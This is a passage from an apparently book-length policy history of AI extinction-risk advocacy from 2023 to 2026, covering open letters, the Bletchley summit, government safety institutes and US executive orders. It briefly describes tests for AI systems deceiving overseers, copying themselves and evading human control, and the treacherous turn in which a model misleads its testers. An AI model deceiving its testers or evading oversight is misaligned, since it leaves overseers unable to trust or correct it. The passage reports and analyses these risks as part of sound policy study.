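The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that the twelve MEPs answered in April, is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. When the letter reached the press on 29 March, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By August 2026 there were 31,810.

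The institute's letter combined ideas from AI ethics and AI risk. The institute asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take everybody's jobs, and whether they should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter's reading list includes both Bostrom's book and a paper that Gebru co-wrote, though Gebru and others dismissed the letter as sensationalist. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

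The signatories wanted AI systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" and claimed in a footnote "ample legal precedent" for this, citing the OECD principles. That claim is overstated, because the principles are not law and their standard, that systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, is far lower.

Few people at the leading laboratories signed the statement, as Roose noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), and the laboratories kept training models. People in Washington still treated the idea of extinction as a joke. *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) reports that the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill literally everyone on Earth.

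At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak more freely about AI's possible harms. He had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In 2016 the White House had set superintelligence aside partly because experts like him placed general AI decades away.

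### Twenty-two words

David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge University, had the idea for a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised it. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The organisers chose the word "extinction" because people in the field avoided it. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his career the subject had been taboo and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. A milder word would have left that taboo in place. One stated aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the worst risks seriously. Common knowledge requires each person to know that the others share their view. Researchers who think they are alone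 in worrying, and expect colleagues to laugh, keep quiet, and their silence makes other worried researchers feel alone too.

The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, collected the signatures with the same problem in mind. In *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, a transcript from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that he sorted people by how many friends they would need to see on the list before joining it. Over about a month, he approached those who would sign alone, then those who needed two or three friends, then those who needed seven. He thinks that emailing everyone at once would have failed completely.

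Some of the more than 350 signatories had waited for others to sign. They may have agreed all along and only feared being first, or they may have followed the crowd, and no one can tell which from the list alone. An official who saw the list might have mistaken it for more than 350 independent judgements about the evidence.

Hendrycks told Roose that he had avoided a list of 30 policies because it would dilute the message. The resulting statement is very different from the two earlier letters.

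| | January 2015 letter | March 2023 letter | May 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the word "extinction" | No | No | Yes |
| What signatories wanted | Research | A six-month pause, regulators, audits, liability | A "global priority", with no measure named |
| Best-known signatories | Hawking and Musk | Musk and Wozniak, with few from leading laboratories | Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

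Two of those three companies did not exist in January 2015. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists among the signatories Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and was the third recipient of that award.

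A person could sign the statement without accepting Bostrom's argument. For example, someone could sign it who thinks machines will always obey but fears that a terrorist will use one to design a virus. The agreements that Stix and Maas recommend include at least a policy measure, whereas the several hundred people who signed the statement agreed only on a concern.

### What officials said, and when

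Officials began to respond almost immediately.

| Date in 2023 | Days after the statement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 May | 1 | Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, reposts it and writes that the government "is looking very carefully at this" |
| 1 June | 2 | President Joe Biden warns that AI could "overtake human thinking" |
| 12 June | 13 | António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, says that the world must take the developers' warnings seriously |
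| 18 July | 49 | The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI |
| 13 September | 106 | Von der Leyen quotes the statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament |

Jean-Pierre didn't laugh this time when asked about the statement. She replied that to seize AI's opportunities "we must first mitigate its risks", but she didn't repeat the word extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* contrasted her earlier laughter with a new federal research plan that called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". The plan was a real change from the White House's position in 2016, but it was published on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it.

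Most of the other responses are also hard to attribute to the statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who head the three companies, had met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris earlier in May, and Altman had asked the Senate for regulation on 16 May. Britain had officially taken the long-term risk seriously since 2021. It announced the Bletchley Park summit eight days after the statement, but the MEPs had already asked for a summit in April. The statement may have affected the timing or tone of that announcement, but it is hard to say more.

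The argument's supporters had gone from a side event in New York in 2015 to the Security Council meeting. Britain chaired the meeting, and the Council adopted nothing. The two outside experts who addressed it were Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, who had sat on the OECD's expert group, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the extinction statement.

Von der Leyen went furthest, citing the statement as a reason for action and proposing an international panel of scientists for AI like the one on climate change. On a generous reading, this made it an official position after 15 weeks, whereas Sunak had only mentioned it in a post. Yet the Commission then helped to negotiate a law that leaves extinction out of its description of systemic risk. Von der Leyen could repeat the statement without changing the bill because the signatories had not asked for any changes to it.

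No government imposed a moratorium after the pause letter, but the MEPs promised new rules in their reply to it. That promise is better evidence of influence on a decision than any we have for the extinction statement, although officials praised the statement much more warmly.

### The companies' interests

Critics immediately asked why companies would warn about their own products. Some suspected that the leaders wanted rules so expensive that no newcomer could compete. In June, an editorial in *Nature* suggested instead that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The first theory predicts that the companies would lobby for strict rules, and the second that they would lobby against them.

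Some signatories resisted regulation in Europe. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that Altman had threatened to leave Europe over the EU's planned rules, then partly retracted the threat. OpenAI had also lobbied for lighter duties, and Google's Marian Croak had done the same thirteen months before she signed the statement. A person can sincerely believe in a danger and still want others to bear the burden of preventing it. The statement suited such people because it proposed no measures.

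Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the list of signatories as a whole. More than 100 professors of AI signed, and Hinton had just left his job at Google. Meta had much the same commercial interest as its rivals but did not take part. A stronger complaint is that honest academics may have given companies credibility that the companies then used. Testing this would require finding a rule that became weaker because of the statement, but the AI Act's rules for those companies' largest models became stricter that same year.

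### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

*Nature*'s editors also made the objection that has lasted longest, urging people to stop talking about a future doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Human Rights Watch and Gebru made similar complaints. On this view, public and government attention is limited, and talk of extinction uses it up.

Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and signed the pause letter, replied with a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He used the example of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or very roughly one accident in 10 million flights. People accept that rate when a few hundred lives are at stake, so the acceptable risk for the whole species should be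 lower still. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent, which is half a million times the accident rate for flights. If the researchers exaggerated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be 500 times that rate.

This is a strong argument against ignoring the risk. It is much less useful to a minister deciding how many of ten staff should work on biased hiring software. Price says a government should deal with both and accepts that it has to choose how to spend its money, but his rule can't be used to decide how to divide it.

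A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a group that works on present harms. These included legal liability for AI developers and giving people the power to override automated decisions. Either measure could help a job applicant rejected by an automated system and also restrain a company building a far more dangerous system.

The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity. Others read five about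 present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows the average change among people who read the extinction headlines. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests a few results will look statistically significant by chance. A dagger marks the results that remained significant after the researchers corrected for this.

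| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28† | not comparable | +0.25† |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18† | not comparable | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories distracted people, the last three rows should be negative, but only one figure is. That figure narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05), and the effect disappeared in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

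The title of the paper is still a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction, but they could have missed a small effect. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press notice, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones. The participants also read a handful of headlines in one sitting, and a year of newspaper coverage might affect readers differently.

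The larger difficulty is that the participants were members of the public, while the objection matters most for officials. A person can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, so a hearing on superintelligence may displace one on facial recognition. To test for distraction in government, researchers would need to measure hearings, staff, money and enforcement before and after May 2023, much as Schiff counted problems in federal documents up to 2020.

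The EU wrote rules for both kinds of harm into the same law, which counts against the objection. But in 2026 it delayed the duties for hiring software while keeping the enforcement date for the largest models, and a critic could fairly cite that in support of the objection. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. This mattered less for the model rules because companies could follow the Code of Practice instead.

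Public pressure probably doesn't explain how quickly governments responded either. The center's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, but people can agree with a pollster without putting any pressure on governments. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Sunak and von der Leyen seem to have been reacting to the statement's signatories.

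### Catastrophe as a story that shapes policy

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader charge than distraction. They write that the story of catastrophic AI is already changing policy and creating political "lock-in", meaning that early choices become hard to reverse. Their examples are:

- von der Leyen's speech;
- Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair a working group on the EU's Code of Practice;
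- a Californian bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and which would have required safety tests for the most advanced models;
- the closeness of Musk, and of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, to the Trump administration.

These examples support the claim very unevenly. The speech only repeated a sentence, whereas Bengio's appointment gave a signatory influence over a text on loss of control. Even so, the Commission may have chosen him simply because he is one of the world's most cited computer scientists. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, so it did not become law.

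The last example, Andreessen's access to the White House, is better evidence that the extinction argument was losing ground there than that it was succeeding. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses his manifesto to represent the people who want AI built faster and regard regulation as a threat to innovation.

Bareis and colleagues offer these cases in the introduction to their review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. In the review itself, they examine what the papers assume and find many bold claims with little support. This is a useful criticism of the literature, but it can't show how the literature affected governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev's evidence has a similar limit. They compare one text from each of three camps and argue that every camp narrows the range of policies people consider. They show what campaigners recommend, but only suggest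 that officials may follow those recommendations.

Krueger, who started the statement, thinks governments did far too little in response. He told the Canadian committee that the world was still not taking the steps needed to prevent extinction, and that AI companies had become harder to regulate because they had grown more powerful since 2023. The Future of Life Institute again made a demand in September 2025, when its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people had signed by August 2026.

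## The Bletchley Park summit and the government safety institutes

On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter reached the press, the British government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a plan to regulate AI without new laws, at least at first. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, warned against "rushing to legislate too early". Existing regulators would apply five principles, such as fairness and accountability, in the industries they already oversaw, but no law would require them to. Ministers had sounded more worried in 2021 than they did in this plan, which mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence in a box about a proposed risk-monitoring team, as an example of a risk with high impact but low probability.

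Seven months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit on the risk of losing control of AI and founded a state body to test for that risk, but he still proposed no law.

### A taskforce changes its purpose

On 24 April Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce, which would report directly to them. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* shows that they mainly wanted Britain to use the models behind chatbots and to have some capability of its own. The money would pay for infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first trials within six months. Safety mattered to them largely because businesses and the public wouldn't adopt systems they didn't trust.

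On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the official account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The government's language was therefore already changing when the extinction statement appeared six days later. Sunak announced the summit two weeks after the meeting.

On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In an April essay for the *Financial Times*, he had argued for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Among other steps, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research ahead of the summit was now "a key focus", and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

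The £100 million stayed the same, but its main purpose changed within eight weeks. The body's name changed more slowly. Donelan's department told UK Parliament that the government announced a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, on 7 September. The body became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, and only then formally handed the work of finding uses for AI in public services back to Donelan's department. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* claims that the body's purpose of evaluating, discussing and mitigating risks "has always been the same" under all three names. That claim is hard to reconcile with the April 2023 announcement.

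In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. He said people didn't need to lose sleep over existential risk right now, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised. He also announced the institute in the speech, according to Donelan's letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023).

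His question is a good argument for testing before legislating, but a weaker one for making the tests voluntary, since a government can require companies to hand over information about something precisely because it doesn't yet understand it.

### What 28 countries signed

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It dealt with "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models and a few specialised systems that might be as dangerous. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, named two risks as the focus: people misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons, and people losing control of advanced systems.

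The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. The declaration also warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase the EU soon copied into its AI Act. It said these risks arose partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. It didn't mention extinction or superintelligence, or suggest that a machine might resist being switched off.

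The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The European Union also signed, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and the words "as appropriate" left each government free not to act. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, a term the British government had used in March 2023.

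Matt Clifford, another technology investor, had negotiated much of this as one of Sunak's two representatives. Six days after the summit, he told MPs that the negotiators had needed to keep the declaration "relatively high-level", and that in the summer they would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

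By that standard the summit succeeded. In 2021 Britain had taken an official position on the risk of losing control of AI, and now 27 other countries had signed a milder version. Governments that disagree about much else could all sign it because it required little of them. Similarly, the researchers who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2015 had agreed only that more research would be useful.

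The countries also agreed to produce a shared report on the science of AI risk, with Bengio as chair. Clifford said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, had inspired the idea. Like that panel, Bengio's group would review existing research without recommending policies. It published its first full report in January 2025.

### The argument about who was invited

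Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter, and Amnesty International and Mozilla signed it. The signatories objected that the government had invited the companies that build frontier systems and shut out the workers and communities that AI already affects. They wrote that for many people the harm was "about being fired from your job by algorithm" or being unfairly profiled for a loan.

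The organisers had defended a small, narrow summit before the letter came out. Tech Monitor reported that Clifford had written that it was "narrowly focused on frontier risk", so it made sense to invite the companies with the most powerful models. The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, had told UKTN (2023) that the size of the venue had forced the government to invite far fewer people than it wanted, though he thought this had also given the summit "real focus and discipline". The government also pointed to its wider consultation. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary records 24 events before the summit, at which people raised bias, job losses and faked videos.

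The guest list supports each side on a different point. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees has 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 companies and other industry participants. The 46 include organisations that study present harms, such as the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded after her work on face-analysis programs. Mozilla's foundation was also on the list, although Mozilla had signed the letter. But the list has no trade unions, so the workers who suffer these harms had few representatives at the summit.

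The stronger part of the complaint is about how the government planned to handle the subjects it left out. In its introduction to the summit, it said that bias and discrimination were best dealt with through existing processes, which in Britain included the work announced in the March white paper. But under that plan, no regulator had a legal duty to apply the fairness principle. Someone unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm would have gained nothing from the discussion at Bletchley and no new right from the white paper.

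Clifford told MPs that he regarded unacceptable bias as a safety risk and that the summit had held sessions on AI's effects on society. His account differs slightly from the government's introduction and suggests that the organisers widened the agenda somewhat, but the main practical result, an agreement on testing, was about extreme risks.

### How a safety institute tests a model

Clifford gave MPs two reasons for having a government body test AI models. Companies can't test properly for some dangers, because they lack the secret knowledge that governments hold about biological weapons or cyberattacks. They are also in a hurry to release their models. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 after it finished building it in the summer of 2022, when it had no serious competitor in chatbots. By late 2023, it risked losing customers to a rival with every month it spent testing.

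The institute first needs access to the model in whatever form the public will get it. If the company plans to release a chatbot, Clifford said, testers should at least be able to use it. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, testers should be able to do that too, because a customer could train it to do something dangerous. If the company plans to publish the whole model, testers need the whole model. The British institute also arranged "logging-free access" so that companies couldn't train later models on its test questions, since a good question about weapons could itself teach how to make them.

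The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out four subjects for testing:

- whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, make weapons or spread disinformation;
- its effects on society, including bias, loss of privacy and psychological harm;
- how easily an attacker can get round its safeguards;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control.

The last of these covers AI systems deceiving the people in charge, copying themselves and adapting to attempts to intervene. Officials also hoped to track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, an idea Good raised in 1965. In her foreword, Donelan quoted Good on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously.

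Nine years after Bostrom's book, a government was paying people to look for some of the behaviour he had predicted. Of the five stages of uptake, this is the clearest case of an institution taking up the superintelligence argument itself, and not only the general wish for safe software. By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers, hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before release. The government promised to continue the institute's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

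### What it cannot do

The British institute can't block the release of a model. Its founders wrote that it was "not a regulator" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". If its testers found that a model could help a terrorist make a virus, they could tell the company and warn ministers, but the company could still release the model unless some other law stopped it.

The institute also depends on companies for access. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the leading companies that discussed testing with ten governments and the EU at Bletchley. Clifford called the result a "landmark agreement" under which companies would work with governments to test their next models before release. But the agreement had no penalties and didn't remove the commercial pressure he had just described. A company losing customers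 to a rival would have the same reason to cut short the government's tests as to cut short its own.

China took part in the rest of the summit but not in this session. Clifford said there had been no disagreement. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and that Britain didn't have the security relationship with China that such intrusive tests require. The agreement therefore left out China, which he described as the second-biggest power in AI on most measures.

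The institute also will not certify that a model is safe. The founding paper warns that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a model can do, and proposes research on cases in which testers underestimate it. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the worst such case, because the system itself would be misleading the testers. The institute is most useful against that danger as an early warning. If weaker models begin to deceive their testers clumsily, officials have some chance of finding out before a model can do it well.

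### From one institute to a network

The United States announced its own institute on the first day of the Bletchley summit, following an executive order from President Joe Biden. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency in the Commerce Department, and like the British one it had no power over model releases. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested models from both companies.

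Other governments mostly used existing organizations. Japan opened an institute inside a technology agency in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that May. South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November. The EU used its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act and can now order a company to withdraw a model. The British and American institutes have never had that power.

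South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety plans before the third summit. Each plan would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

This addressed the gap that Bletchley had left, because companies had now promised to hold back dangerous models. But each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether its models had reached it, and a government could do little about a broken promise except complain. The companies had at least written down in advance what they would consider too dangerous, which makes it harder for them to quietly redefine the limit once a profitable model has crossed it.

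Ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul that their institutes would cooperate. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, only a year after Britain opened the first institute. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU, though Australia joined before it had an institute. They tried out shared tests on a model from Meta. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

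### Paris

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It invited far more people than Britain had and put jobs, the environment and public benefit on the agenda, so the critics of Bletchley got much of what they had asked for. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. British officials said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

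Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because he thought governments had paid too little attention to the dangers of advanced AI. The unions and campaigners had used the same phrase about Bletchley, but for a different reason. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

Within 15 months, the summits had dropped the subject Sunak created them to discuss. The institutes lasted longer because they had staff, budgets and agreements with companies.

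### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

| New name | Change in remit | Budget | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Dropped bias and free speech, added criminal misuse | About $80 million a year by 2026 | Still studies loss of control |
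| CAISI, June 2025 | More on national security, foreign rivals and help for industry | About $10 million a year, as in 2024 | Kept testing, including Chinese models |
| CAISSI, 2026 | Staff report informally to the White House | $10 million a year | Has stopped publishing its research |

The British institute's focus changed only in part. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Campaigners had accused Sunak of neglecting present harms, and the institute had been one of the few places he had given them. It continued to work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which does not fit easily within the ordinary meaning of security. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister,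 and describes its mission in terms Hogarth could have used in 2023, as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

In Washington, the first renaming came with a sharper change of tone. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. But it kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bostrom didn't ask for a centre that helps its own industry and tests its rivals' products, but this work takes much the same skills as what he did ask for.

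The second renaming put Bostrom's word into the title of a government agency, but this is weak evidence that his argument had prevailed, because "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, notes this preference and also describes trouble at the centre. The director lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

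Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think a tiny office might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news website The Information, adds that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the centre. Three of the centre's senior staff were to move to the White House and report to them.

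Closeness to the head of government doesn't by itself make a testing body less honest. Britain's taskforce reported directly to Sunak from the start, which helped it hire people and get access to models. The lack of published findings is more worrying. If a body publishes what it found, it can embarrass a company even when it can't block a release, and outsiders can check whether its findings have changed to suit a minister. If it publishes nothing, only the company and the White House know what the tests showed. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

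## United States executive orders on AI, 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, President Joe Biden signed a 36-page executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so it can take effect within weeks. But it can impose new duties on companies only where Congress has already granted the president that power, and the next president can cancel it by signing another order.

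President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order less than 15 months after it was issued. In 2026 he took up some of the same concerns and made Bostrom's word the official name for AI.

### What Biden ordered

Most of the eight principles in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) would have looked familiar to the people who wrote the OECD's list. They include safety, privacy, fair treatment of workers, and equity and civil rights. Unlike the OECD, Biden attached tasks and deadlines to them:

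- The attorney general had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including risk scores of the kind ProPublica had investigated in 2016.
- The health department had to publish a plan for states that use algorithms to run public benefits. It was to cover telling recipients about the algorithm and letting them appeal to a human reviewer.
- The labour department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI.
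- The housing department had to issue guidance on programs that screen tenants.

These tasks produced reports, plans and guidance, but none of them gave companies a new duty to be fair. Biden mostly told officials to enforce anti-discrimination laws that Congress had already passed.

Biden did put a new duty on companies in the part of his order about dangerous abilities. The commerce secretary had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company building a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Biden gave three examples: a model could help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

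Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters would pass that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. EU negotiators used the same threshold in a draft four weeks later, then cut it tenfold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, Biden set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

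Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. At first, these results had to include any tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself. Companies did not have to run these tests, and they could still release a model that did badly.

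| Part of the order | Nearest older idea | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Report on risk scores and predictive policing | Research on biased algorithms | Attorney general |
| Notice and human review in public benefits | The principles of transparency and human oversight | Health and agriculture departments |
| Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Fear that people will misuse AI | Companies |
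| Evasion of human control through deception | Bostrom's treacherous turn | Companies |
| Tests for self-replication | Omohundro's argument that machines have reason to keep themselves running | Companies |

The resemblance to Bostrom doesn't prove that he influenced Biden's order, which does not use the word "superintelligence" or mention extinction. But the order is closer to Bostrom here than recital 110 of the EU's AI Act is, because the recital does not mention deception.

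Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. He used defence law to learn about dangerous models, much as the EU had used product-safety law to enforce ethics principles. In September 2024, four months before Biden left office, the Commerce Department tried to make the duty harder to undo by putting it in a regulation, which an agency normally can't repeal without consulting the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the proposal. Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

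### Revocation on the first day

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was the 59th of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" in general terms, but gives no reason specific to AI.

Trump gave his reasons in a second order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. He wrote that existing AI policies were "barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free from "engineered social agendas". The second complaint is plainly about fairness and equity. He made no comparable complaint about testing models for help with biological weapons, but that requirement was also in the order he had revoked, so it ended too.

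The revocation didn't automatically undo everything agencies had done under Biden. Trump told his advisers to review all of it, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American "global AI dominance". The testing institute continued under a new name. The laws against discrimination also remained in force, since only Congress can repeal them, but officials no longer had instructions to apply them to AI.

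Biden's reporting duty was due to start by late January 2024, 18 months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, but it ended six months before the EU's duties took effect. The EU later needed eight months and the agreement of Parliament and the member states just to postpone part of its AI Act.

Trump's order kept one piece of AI ethics from Biden's, the definition of "artificial intelligence". Both orders cite a 2021 law that had copied the OECD's definition. A president couldn't revoke the definition because Congress had enacted it, and had little reason to try because it imposed no requirements on anyone.

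### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after the revocation, Trump signed his own order on the dangers of advanced models, the three-page *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). In it, he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years but said advanced AI raised new national security questions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the country ahead in AI.

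The scheme for new models works as follows:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
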